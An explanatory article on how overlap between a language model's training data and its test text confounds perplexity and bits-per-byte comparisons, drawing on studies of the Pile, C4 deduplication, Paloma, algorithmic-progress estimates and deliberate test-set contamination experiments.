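# Training-data overlap as a confound in language-model perplexity comparisons

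## What does perplexity measure, and what counts as overlap with the training data?

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. Researchers use it to rank models and to test whether a new method improves an existing model. Both uses assume that the text is new to the models. This is now hard to ensure because developers train large models on much of the public web, and often on the same public collections from which researchers take their test texts. Training-data overlap occurs when a model's training data contains the test text itself or many other documents from the same collection.

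A difference in overlap between two models is a confound because it could by itself produce the gap in their perplexity scores. A reader who overlooks it may credit the gap to a better design when the lower-perplexity model had simply trained on more text similar to the test text.

### From tokens to perplexity

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way to build this vocabulary, which starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring entries as a new entry until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words become single tokens, while the tokenizer (the program that splits text) breaks rare words into several. Two models with different vocabularies therefore split the same sentence in different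 places.

At each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To score the text, an evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and does this at every position. Multiplying those probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text. For a long text that product is too small for a computer to store, so evaluators add logarithms instead. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability: zero if the model was certain of the token, and further below zero the less likely the model rated it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

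$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better, and the lowest possible value is 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens at every step has a perplexity of k.

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use a toy language with three words: red, blue and green. One model gives each word a probability of one third, so its perplexity on the sequence "red red red red blue" is 3. A second model, whose training data was mostly red, gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It assigns the sequence a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.041, for a perplexity of 1.89. The second model's perplexity is lower only because its training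 data was more like the test sequence.

### Bits per byte

Because perplexity is an average per token, it depends on how long the tokens are, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that two perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. The usual way round this is to divide by something that no tokenizer can change, namely the length of the text in bytes. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text; a plain English letter takes one.) Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, give the conversion:

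$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L_T}{L_B}\cdot\frac{\ell}{\ln 2} = \frac{L_T}{L_B}\cdot\log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

L_T is the length of the text in tokens, L_B is its length in bytes, and ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 16 on a text whose tokens average four bytes each. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, so the model needs 4 bits per token. Dividing by four bytes per token gives 1 bit per byte.

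Now suppose a second model gives the same text the same total probability, but its tokenizer cuts the text into two-byte pieces. It also scores 1 bit per byte, but its perplexity is 4. A reader who compared this with the first model's perplexity of 16 would wrongly conclude that the second model is much better.

In practice, the ratio of tokens to bytes varies a good deal between kinds of text. Using the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Gao and colleagues counted 0.29335 tokens per byte across their whole corpus, or about 3.4 bytes per token. The ratio ranged from 0.20 for abstracts of medical research grants to 0.81 for mathematics problems. Small differences in bits per byte can also correspond to large differences in perplexity. At the average ratio, an increase of 0.1 bits per byte raises per-token perplexity by about 27%.

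### Why the text should be new to the model

Training adjusts a model so that it gives higher probability to its training text. If the test text was part of the training data, the model's score on it partly measures that adjustment. Jurafsky and Martin call the resulting probability "artificially high". Serrano and colleagues compare the situation to a student who gets the final exam weeks early, so that the instructor can't tell from a high mark whether the student learned the material. They add that a model powerful enough to memorize long passages could reach a perplexity close to 1 on them.

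The usual safeguard is a held-out split. Before training, researchers divide the corpus into a large training split, a small validation split for decisions made during development, and a small test split for the final score. The model trains only on the training split.

A held-out split contains new documents of the same kind as the training documents, which is intended in the textbook procedure. Jurafsky and Martin recommend a test set that reflects the intended use (chemistry lectures, if the model is to transcribe chemistry lectures) and training data of a similar genre. They also train both models being compared on the same training split. In one example, they trained three simple models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested them on 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used a single preceding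 word 170, and the one that used two preceding words 109. All three had the same chance to learn the newspaper's style, so the differences come from how much context each model used.

Comparisons between ready-made pretrained models lack that symmetry. Each model was first trained on its own body of text, called its pretraining corpus, and a split held out from one model's corpus may be unlike the text another model was trained on.

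### The Pile

Much of the evidence on overlap comes from one corpus, the Pile, a collection of mostly English text that EleutherAI, an open research group, released for training large language models. It holds 825 GiB from 22 sources, including a filtered web crawl, biomedical papers, computer code, American court opinions, Wikipedia, patent backgrounds, chat logs and emails from the energy company Enron. Gao and colleagues proposed using it to test models as well as train them, and published it in training, validation and test splits. The validation and test splits each contain 0.1% of the data, chosen uniformly at random, and each is larger than 1 GiB.

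Gao and colleagues included multiple copies of the sources they rated highly, including three of Wikipedia, so random sampling could have put one copy of an article in the test split and another in the training split. They therefore removed from the training split anything that also appeared verbatim in the held-out data.

*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX among the models trained on the corpus. Pythia, a model family that researchers often use to study training, was also trained on it. "Pretrained on the Pile" normally means pretrained on its training split. Research on membership inference, which tries to guess from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, depends on this reading. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) treats passages from the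 training split as text Pythia was trained on and passages from the test split as text it was not. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses the same division. So a Pile test document may be entirely new to Pythia, even though Pythia was trained on hundreds of gigabytes of text from the same sources.

### Source overlap and text overlap

Two different situations hide behind the remark that a model "has seen" an evaluation corpus.

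Source overlap means that the model trained on other documents from the corpus that supplied the evaluation set. Pythia, for example, has source overlap with the Pile's test split. When an evaluator scores it on a court opinion from that split, Pythia has already trained on many other opinions, including their citation formats and stock phrases, but not on that one.

Text overlap means that the model trained on the evaluation text itself, or on passages copied or nearly copied from it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that one 61-word passage of promotional prose about wedding decorations occurs 61,036 times in the training split of C4, a large public corpus of cleaned web pages, and 61 times in its validation split. A model trained on C4 has had many chances to memorize this passage, so its score on the passage shows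 little about how well it predicts other text.

Either kind of overlap can occur without the other. If a web crawl includes a blog post that reproduces a Wikipedia article, a model trained on the crawl has text overlap with a Wikipedia test set containing that article, even if its training data did not include the Wikipedia collection.

The word "contamination" blurs the distinction, partly because its meaning shifts with the task. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define it as a leak of information about the correct answers. By that definition, training on only the questions from a question-answering test does not generally count, and neither does training on similar material from the same domain. They make an exception for perplexity, where the text itself is the answer. They also gave GPT-2 Large extra training on either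 test items or different items from the same datasets, and the different items often helped just as much. A score alone therefore cannot identify the kind of overlap behind it. Their tasks were summarization and question answering, so the result does not carry over exactly to perplexity, but it is a good reason to check the data before attributing a suspiciously good score to memorization.

### How text overlap survives a clean split

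A split separates documents, but two documents can contain the same words. Near-duplicates, for example, are documents that match except for small changes such as names or dates. Lee and colleagues show two flight advertisements from C4 with the same sentences in the same order, one for flights from Halifax to Basel and the other for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Another pair, from a benchmark of news sentences, differs only by a comma.

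Simple filters miss such pairs. The makers of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs by computing a hash of each one, a short code that matches only when the text is identical. Changing a single city name changes the code. After that filtering, Lee and colleagues still found that 4.6% of C4's validation examples had a near-duplicate in the training split. For RealNews, a corpus of news articles whose makers had also tried to remove duplicates, the share was over 14%.

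The Pile has the same weakness. Removing verbatim matches leaves near-duplicates in place. Because of limited computer memory, Gao and colleagues searched for near-duplicates only within two of the 22 sources, both web scrapes, and found duplicate rates of 26% and 28%. They warn that some documents may still appear in more than one split.

The other source of overlap is quotation, which careful splitting can't prevent. Two judges may quote the same statute, or two programmers may paste in the same licence notice. Duan and colleagues measured this overlap in the Pile by checking whether each run of seven consecutive words in a test document appeared anywhere in the training split. On average, 32.5% of the runs in Wikipedia articles did, as did 39.3% in arXiv papers, 62.3% in court opinions and 76.9% in code from GitHub.

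Those percentages overstate the problem if one reads them as text overlap. A seven-word match can be just a stock phrase, and the matches for one test document may be scattered over many unrelated training documents. A model that has learned stock phrases has learned something real about the genre, which belongs under source overlap. Researchers have to choose how long a match must be to count as a copied passage. Lee and colleagues set their threshold for exact matches at 50 tokens. A test set called "clean" may still share passages with the training data that are shorter than the chosen threshold.

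### What else moves the number

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), who built a perplexity benchmark called Paloma, list leaked test data as one of five things that can distort a perplexity comparison. The others are the order of the training data, the size of the test sample, the vocabulary, and the format in which the evaluator feeds text to the model. They regard bits per byte as only a partial fix for differences in vocabulary and prefer to give every model the same tokenizer where they can.

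Format can have a large effect on perplexity. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (1,024 for GPT-2), so an evaluator has to cut a long text into windows, and the first tokens of each window have almost no context before them. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of Hugging Face's software documentation, scores GPT-2 Large on the same small Wikipedia test set in two ways. The perplexity is 19.44 with separate windows and 16.44, or 15% lower, with windows that overlap by half, which gives most tokens at least 512 others before them.

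Perplexity also depends on how evaluators handle documents. Gao and colleagues score each document by itself, whereas many evaluators join documents end to end, which changes the context the model has at the start of each one. How the raw files are cleaned can have a far larger effect. Magnusson and colleagues report that one model had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from one collection and 391,171 on arXiv papers from another, although the two collections cover overlapping material. They give this example while warning that such differences can come from how the compilers processed the files rather than from the writing in the papers.

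## What does a perplexity gap mean when only one model was pretrained on the evaluation corpus?

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of the Pile and compared it with davinci, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which they took to have 175 billion parameters. The small model did better on some of the Pile's text. On biomedical papers from the test split, it scored 0.633 bits per byte and davinci scored 0.654. The gap was wider on the Enron emails, where the small model scored 0.830 and davinci scored 1.020. On the test split as a whole, davinci was well ahead, with 0.718 against the small model's 0.943.

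OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on web pages and books, so the small model's training data overlapped far more with the sources of the papers and emails. Even if neither model had trained on the test documents themselves, the meaning of the gap would depend on what the reader wants to know.

Someone choosing a model to predict new biomedical papers can compare the perplexity scores directly, as long as the test documents resemble the ones the model will be used on. Training on biomedical papers is part of why the small model predicts them well, and it will help just as much with next month's papers.

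Pretraining only one model on the evaluation corpus confounds comparisons of architectures or training methods. The small model's lead on biomedical papers can't be evidence that its design is better, because Gao and colleagues based that design on GPT-3's.

By contrast, a developer deciding what to train the next model on wants to measure the effect of exposure to the corpus, so correcting for exposure would remove that effect. Measuring it requires models that differ only in their training corpus, but the small model and davinci also differ enormously in size.

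### One design, different training text

An experiment on Korean text measures the effect of source overlap fairly cleanly. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained seven models with the same design, size and vocabulary, each on one kind of text: blogs, community posts, news, comments, question-and-answer pages, encyclopedias, and a mixed public collection. They scored every model on 10,000 held-out examples of each kind. The corpus's builders had removed very similar documents, so overlap between the training and held-out text should have been small.

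Each model had the lowest perplexity of the seven on its own kind of text. On question-and-answer pages, the model trained on such pages scored 50 and the blog model 139. On blogs, the blog model scored 127 and the question-and-answer model 232. The encyclopedia model was trained on only 1.7 billion tokens and had by far the worst perplexity over all seven kinds of text, 549. The blog model was trained on 150 billion tokens and had the best, 152. Yet on encyclopedia text, the encyclopedia model scored 73 and the blog model 108.

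An evaluator who had only the encyclopedia test set and thought the seven models had different architectures would have ranked the weakest one first. Shin and colleagues guarded against a related mistake when they reported results for models trained on several kinds of text. They italicized those models' perplexities so that readers would not compare them directly with the single-corpus results, because a model trained on more of the test domains generally has lower perplexity.

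How much would a change of architecture have moved these numbers by comparison? Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied a closely related question with more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at various stages of training). They plotted each model's loss on one text against the same model's loss on another, where loss is the average negative log-probability. The points fall on a curve:

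$$L_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

L_x and L_y are the model's losses on the two texts, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that any amount of training on the given corpus could reach on them, and K and κ are fitted constants. More training or a larger model moves the pair of losses down the same curve, while changing the pretraining corpus produces a different curve. Replacing Llama, a transformer like GPT-3, with Mamba, which processes text by a quite different mechanism, hardly shifted the curve.

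If model A beats model B on the Pile but loses to it on ordinary web pages, the difference is more likely to come from their training data than their architectures. A better architecture may still reach a lower perplexity with the same amount of computation, but to measure that, a researcher has to train both architectures on the same corpus.

Gao and colleagues ran the reverse experiment. They trained three models of identical design on equal amounts of text from the Pile, from raw Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and from CC-100, a filtered version of that archive. On the Pile's test split, the models scored 0.943, 1.128 and 1.329 bits per byte respectively. They took this as a sign of better generalization across domains, but the result doesn't support that conclusion, because the test split comes from the same 22 sources as the Pile's training split. The Pile model's lead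 was also largest in the domains where the web corpora contained the least relevant text. On computer code it scored 0.560 against 1.651 for the CC-100 model, while on the Pile's own web pages the scores were 0.999 and 1.087.

That last pair still counts in the Pile's favor, because the model did no worse on web text despite spending much of its training on other material. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity was 12.8, worse than the CC-100 model's 11.8. The experiment is good evidence that the Pile is the better corpus for predicting code, court opinions and scientific papers, but much weaker evidence that it makes a better model in general.

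### Six models on 546 kinds of text

A fairer test of a corpus uses text from many sources, including some that favour rival corpora. Magnusson and colleagues designed Paloma this way, with test text from 16 sources divided into 546 domains, such as a single discussion forum or field of science. They trained six 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each. The models share a design, vocabulary and training procedure but differ in their corpus: the Pile, Dolma, RedPajama, C4, RefinedWeb or mC4-en. The last three consist entirely of filtered Common Crawl pages, while the others add material such as books, code and academic papers. Before training, Magnusson and colleagues compared most of the test text with the corpora and removed documents that shared paragraphs with it.

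The three models trained only on Common Crawl had higher overall perplexity on the benchmark. Part of that gap reflects the choice of test text, because Paloma samples each domain about equally and most of its domains come from outside Common Crawl. The overall figure therefore favours corpora with varied sources, as Magnusson and colleagues themselves point out.

The results for single domains are more informative. The perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers, cited earlier to show the effect of file processing, is the C4 model's score on papers from RedPajama. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would score about 50,000, the number of tokens in it. The C4 model's perplexity is almost eight times that, which means it assigned high probability to the wrong tokens.

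RedPajama's version of the papers contains a lot of LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians and physicists write in, and C4's filters are meant to discard anything that isn't natural language. The C4 model scored 14 on Dolma's academic papers. It lacked exposure to a format, so its arXiv score is a very poor measure of how well it handles science. The other two Common Crawl models also had spikes, both on programs written in Max, a language for making music. RefinedWeb's model reached 21,652 and mC4-en's reached 1,409.

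Spikes like these can also dominate an average. RedPajama has seven domains, so a single value of 391,171 adds about 56,000 to the mean perplexity across them. Magnusson and colleagues trained only one model per corpus because of the cost, so nobody knows how much the heights of the spikes would change in a second run. But all three Common Crawl models had such spikes, while the models trained on more varied text mostly improved steadily, so the spikes are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

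Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the Pile model benefits from exposure to particular scientific and programming domains, rather than from being better at science and code in general. They ordered the domains by median perplexity over the six models and compared each model with the median. If a corpus simply made a model better, its lead should be about the same from one domain to the next. The gap between the RedPajama and Pile models is steady across 100 Reddit forums. On scientific papers and programming languages, however, the Pile model's perplexity is well below the median in some domains but not in others.

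This reading is reasonable for the scientific papers, though Magnusson and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and did not check which fields the Pile covers best. The code results are harder to interpret. Lines of code are short and repeat often, so the researchers did not remove matching code from the training data. Some of the Pile model's lead on code could therefore come from text overlap.

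### Does the advantage carry over to other tasks?

Developers usually want a corpus that makes a model more useful, and text prediction is only a proxy for usefulness. Magnusson and colleagues therefore ranked their six models by perplexity on each of the 16 sources and by accuracy on each of eight question-answering and reasoning tasks, then computed the rank correlation for every source-task pair. They don't state which sign is favourable, but the pairs they single out as related have negative correlations, which suggests that a negative value means lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy.

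Three quarters of the 128 correlations lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the larger ones include both positive and negative values. HellaSwag, a task in which the model picks the sensible continuation of a short description, has a correlation of −0.77 with perplexity on C4 and 0.94 with perplexity on RedPajama. If a negative correlation means that models with lower perplexity do better on the task, the models that predicted RedPajama best tended to be the worst at HellaSwag.

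With six models, however, such figures can easily arise by chance. Two random rankings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.94 in either direction about once in 60 tries. A table of 128 values should therefore contain about two that strong, and this one contains two. Magnusson and colleagues also urge caution. When they compared the models' rankings on the same task at neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation averaged only 0.513, so the task rankings were unstable. The table doesn't support the idea that lower perplexity on any one source predicts better performance across tasks, and it can't establish which sources predict which tasks.

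The Korean experiment supports the same doubt with larger differences. Shin and colleagues measured few-shot learning, in which a model sees a few worked examples in its input before answering a new question. The model trained on community posts had the second-lowest overall perplexity of the seven, 171, but answered only 3% of reading-comprehension questions exactly. The model trained on the mixed public collection had a perplexity of 226 and answered 30% exactly. As a single model trained, however, its perplexity and accuracy improved together. Perplexity therefore seems decent for tracking progress on a fixed corpus but poor for choosing between corpora.

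### Correcting GPT-3's score for unequal exposure

Gao and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the Pile were least like GPT-3's training data. GPT-3's raw scores could not tell them, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others for any model. The ideal experiment would have been to train a second GPT-3 on the Pile and compare the two, which they could not afford. They used their 1.3-billion-parameter Pile model as a substitute. In simplified notation, their formula is:

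$$\Delta = (G_s - G_w) - (P_s - P_w)$$

G is GPT-3's score in bits per byte, and P is the small model's. The subscript s stands for the part of the Pile under study, and w for OpenWebText2, a part made of web pages recommended by Reddit users, which closely resembles GPT-3's training data. The first bracket is how much worse GPT-3 scores on the part under study than on those web pages. The second is the same difference for the small model, which trained on both, so it should reflect how much harder the part under study is to predict. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part of GPT-3's difference that is due to lack of exposure. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

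Davinci is much larger than the Pile model and so has an advantage on every kind of text. The subtraction cancels that advantage only if it is the same number of bits per byte on each kind. The published scores allow a test of this, because Gao and colleagues also scored ada, the smallest GPT-3 model available to them. Ada and davinci belong to the same family, so the gain from ada to davinci should mostly reflect size.

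| Test text | Davinci | Pile model | Δ | Gain from ada to davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 0.624 | 0.994 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Books3 | 0.705 | 1.073 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 0.595 | 0.896 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.947 | 1.427 | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| Patent backgrounds | 0.528 | 0.673 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| PubMed Central | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics problems | 2.023 | 1.521 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

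The results for Books3 and Wikipedia are reassuring because GPT-3 had trained on those or very similar texts and its handicap on them is close to zero, as Gao and colleagues noted in their own check. But the gain from size, in the last column, varies widely across the Pile, from 0.15 bits per byte on patents to 0.39 on YouTube subtitles.

This matters for the small values of Δ. Size helps 0.15 more on subtitles than on web pages, and adding that difference to the −0.11 for subtitles gives a small handicap of about 0.03. Without the correction, the value would mean that GPT-3 was better prepared for subtitles than for the web pages it trained on. For patents, the correction lowers the 0.22 by nearly half. The large values remain large, at 0.35 for PubMed Central and about 0.93 for mathematics problems. These corrections are only rough, because the step from ada to davinci may not help by the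 same amount as the step from the Pile model to davinci.

Magnusson and colleagues found the same unevenness in Pythia, whose models all trained on the Pile, so differences in corpus cannot explain it. As the models grew from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, they typically improved about twice as fast in the most improved domain as in the least improved one.

Gao and colleagues warned that effects of this kind could confound their measure. They also raised a second problem, which ada's scores can't resolve: a very large model may generalize so well to some kinds of text that training on them directly would add little. The small model's gain from exposure would then overstate GPT-3's potential gain. Their formula is a sensible way to find the texts on which GPT-3 was badly underexposed, but it doesn't measure what GPT-3 would have scored after training on the Pile.

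### Perplexities published years apart

The confound is harder to notice when the models come from different papers and different years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published perplexities for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The test sets were WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which consists of newspaper articles. They wanted to separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to larger models and more data, so they fitted an equation of this form:

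$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

L is the natural logarithm of perplexity, N the number of parameters, D the size of the training set in tokens, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The other letters are fitted constants. The two terms that depend on the year capture any improvement that N and D can't explain, which Ho and colleagues interpret as algorithmic progress. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months. For a fixed amount of computation, a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%.

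D counts tokens regardless of what kind of text they come from. If developers in later years trained on text that was more like Wikipedia, the year terms would absorb the benefit, and it would look like better algorithms. Ho and colleagues discuss this possibility and illustrate it with the experiment by Gao and colleagues described above. The model trained on CC-100 had a perplexity of 8.27 on WikiText, and the one trained on the Pile, which includes Wikipedia, had 5.59. The two models had the same design and amount of training data, and Gao and colleagues had removed passages that matched the test set. Changing the corpus alone cut perplexity by 32%, which equals nearly four years of algorithmic progress at 10% a year.

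The direction of the bias is hard to predict because training data has changed over time. Many early models trained only on the benchmark's own training split, so they had complete source overlap. Developers then trained large models, including GPT-2, on web text without Wikipedia, which made GPT-2's WikiText scores worse. Developers of later models commonly included Wikipedia again. Anyone who compares GPT-2 with one of these later models on WikiText will credit the newer design with some of the improvement that came from training on Wikipedia.

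Ho and colleagues expect the effect on their overall estimate to be minor, because most of their models come from the period of large-scale pretraining. That seems fair for the long trend, since a decline of 10% a year compounds to almost 70% over eleven years, and a single shift of 32% in some of the models could not produce that. But a shift of that size could easily decide a comparison between two models published three years apart. Ho and colleagues also concede that their equation can't separate better data from better use of data. Their result is therefore safest to read as an estimate of the computation needed to reach a given perplexity in a given year, whatever the reason.

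Later work has questioned the size of the trend on other grounds. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that the estimate is biased if developers whose algorithms are better in ways the data don't record also choose different amounts of computation. The choice of corpus is also missing from the equation and may have changed along with the variables in it.

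Experiments avoid these problems because the researcher sets the conditions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained their own transformers and LSTMs (the leading design before the transformer) on web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They attribute most of the progress they can account for to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to a better balance between model size and data.

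Drawing on earlier studies, they estimated that better data selection contributed at most a threefold gain, but considered the figure too uncertain to include in their totals. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain is only about a ninth of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. But the threefold figure measures the computation that better data saves in general. The benefit of training on Wikipedia before a test on Wikipedia is a separate quantity and could be larger.

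## How much does perplexity fall when the test text itself was in the training data?

Suppose that 5% of the tokens in a test set come from passages that a model trained on, and that this exposure cuts the model's loss on those passages from 3.0 to 0.5 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones.) The average loss is then 0.95 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.875, and perplexity falls from 20.1 to 17.7, or by 12%. In general, if a share f of the test tokens overlaps with the training data, and exposure lowers the loss on those tokens by d nats, then

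$$\frac{\text{perplexity with overlap}}{\text{perplexity without overlap}} = e^{-fd}$$

Loss can't fall below zero, which limits how much a small overlap can lower perplexity. If 1% of the tokens overlap and their loss would otherwise be 3.0, perplexity falls by at most 3%, even if the model predicts the leaked passages perfectly. If the whole test set leaks, perplexity can fall to 1.

### Near-duplicates in standard validation sets

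Lee and colleagues made early measurements of both f and d. The share of validation examples with near-duplicates in the training data was 4.60% for C4, 14.35% for RealNews, 4.92% for the One Billion Word Benchmark (single sentences from news commentary), and 0.72% for Wiki-40B (Wikipedia articles). These are shares of documents, but the formula uses shares of tokens. In C4, 1.38% of validation tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared verbatim in the training split. If a model with a loss of 3.0 predicted all of those tokens perfectly, its perplexity on the full validation set would fall by 4%.

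They then scored models that other researchers had released. One was Transformer-XL, trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, and the others were two sizes of GROVER, trained on RealNews.

| Model | Perplexity on the whole validation set | On near-duplicates of training text | On unique text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

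Transformer-XL's perplexity is 7.7% lower on the whole set than on unique sentences. That is most of a year's progress at the 10% a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. The GROVER perplexities are lower by 1.8% and 3.2%. With a share of 14.35% and a drop of 0.21 nats, the formula predicts a fall of 2.9% for GROVER-XL, which is nearly right. For Transformer-XL it predicts only 4.1%, perhaps because the duplicated sentences are longer than average.

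Some of the gap between duplicated and unique text may not come from exposure. Much of the duplicated text in C4 is computer-generated, which probably makes it easy for any model to predict. To deal with this, Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two versions with duplicates removed. All the models had similar perplexity on unique validation examples, but those trained without the duplicates had markedly higher perplexity on the duplicated examples. Since every model scored the same examples, easy text can't explain that difference.

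Deduplication did not make the models worse in general. On Wiki-40B, one of the models trained on deduplicated data had a perplexity almost 3 points lower than the model trained on the original C4.

### What would the model have scored without the exposure?

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorization as the effect of training on a text on the model's log-probability for that same text. Divided by the number of tokens, this is the d of the formula. Measuring it directly would take a second model trained on everything except that text. They avoid the cost with the difference-in-differences method that Gao and colleagues applied to GPT-3, this time comparing points in training rather than models:

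$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

Here Ȳ is the average log-probability of a group of texts, g is the step at which the model trained on the group, c is a later checkpoint, and ∞ marks held-out texts that the model never trained on. The first bracket is how much the model improved on the trained texts after training on them, and the second is how much it improved on the held-out texts over the same period. The held-out texts come from the same corpus, so what the model learns about the corpus in general raises both brackets and cancels out. The difference therefore measures the effect of text overlap without that of source overlap.

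Lesci and colleagues found that the effect is stronger and lasts longer in larger Pythia models. It also depends on the learning rate and on when the text appears in training.

### Copies of a mathematics test set

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into educational web text and trained models of five sizes on it, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. The test set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the length of training stayed the same.

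Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla ratio, after a 2022 model trained that way, and it makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The smallest model therefore trained on 680 million tokens and the largest on 6.9 billion. One copy of the test set made up 0.2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.02% of the largest model's. At 316 copies, those shares were 65% and 6%.

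For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve to the models' losses on the test set:

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

C is the computation spent on training, and C₀ and α are fitted constants. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain after unlimited computation. With no copies, E is 3.594 nats, a perplexity of about 36. With 316 copies, it is 0.0347 nats, a perplexity of 1.04. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, if the curves hold at any scale, adding one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited computation on the clean corpus would.

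That condition may not hold. The floor was extrapolated from five small models, with one training run each, and 36 is a high perplexity for a model of unlimited size. The test set's share of the training data also shrinks as the models grow, because R stays fixed while the corpus gets larger. Extending the curve to unlimited computation therefore assumes that one copy keeps its effect in an endlessly large corpus. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, that most of the models trained on one copy of the test set predicted it better than the largest clean model did.

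Some of this improvement may come from source overlap rather than text overlap. A copy of the test set contains 5,000 problems in the same layout, full of mathematical notation that may be rare in ordinary web text, so training on the other 4,999 can help a model predict any one problem. In the same study, fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also lowered the test loss of models trained on few or no copies of the test set. Comparing zero copies with one copy can't separate the two effects.

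Accuracy was much less sensitive than loss. The share of problems the models solved stayed near the clean baseline up to about 10 copies, then jumped at about 100. Checking only benchmark accuracy would miss a leak that had already distorted perplexity.

### Passages inserted at known counts

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, built larger models in matched pairs. One model of each pair trained on filtered web text, and the other trained on the same text with book passages, Wikipedia passages, invented biographies and test questions inserted. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers randomly chose whether to insert each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They had first removed web documents that matched the passages, so these counts should be close to the true ones. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08%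 of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

They measured how well loss alone separates inserted passages from passages omitted at random. The score, AUC, is the probability that a random inserted passage has a lower loss than a random omitted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows the AUC on passages from little-read books for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The model in the last column is a control trained on none of the passages.

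| Times inserted | 1B model | 8B model | 8B model without insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

A single exposure is barely detectable here, with the 8B model at 0.539 and the control at 0.522. By 64 exposures, the same model has a lower loss on nearly every inserted passage than on the omitted ones. The 1B model needs more copies to reach the same point.

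One copy has a larger effect than an "infinite" amount of computation in one study and almost no effect in the other, partly because the studies measure different things. Passages vary a great deal in how hard they are to predict, and that variation can hide a small fall in average loss. If losses were normally distributed across passages with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, an AUC of 0.539 would correspond to an average drop of 0.04 nats, or 4% in perplexity. The true spread may be different, but an AUC near chance doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close comparison.

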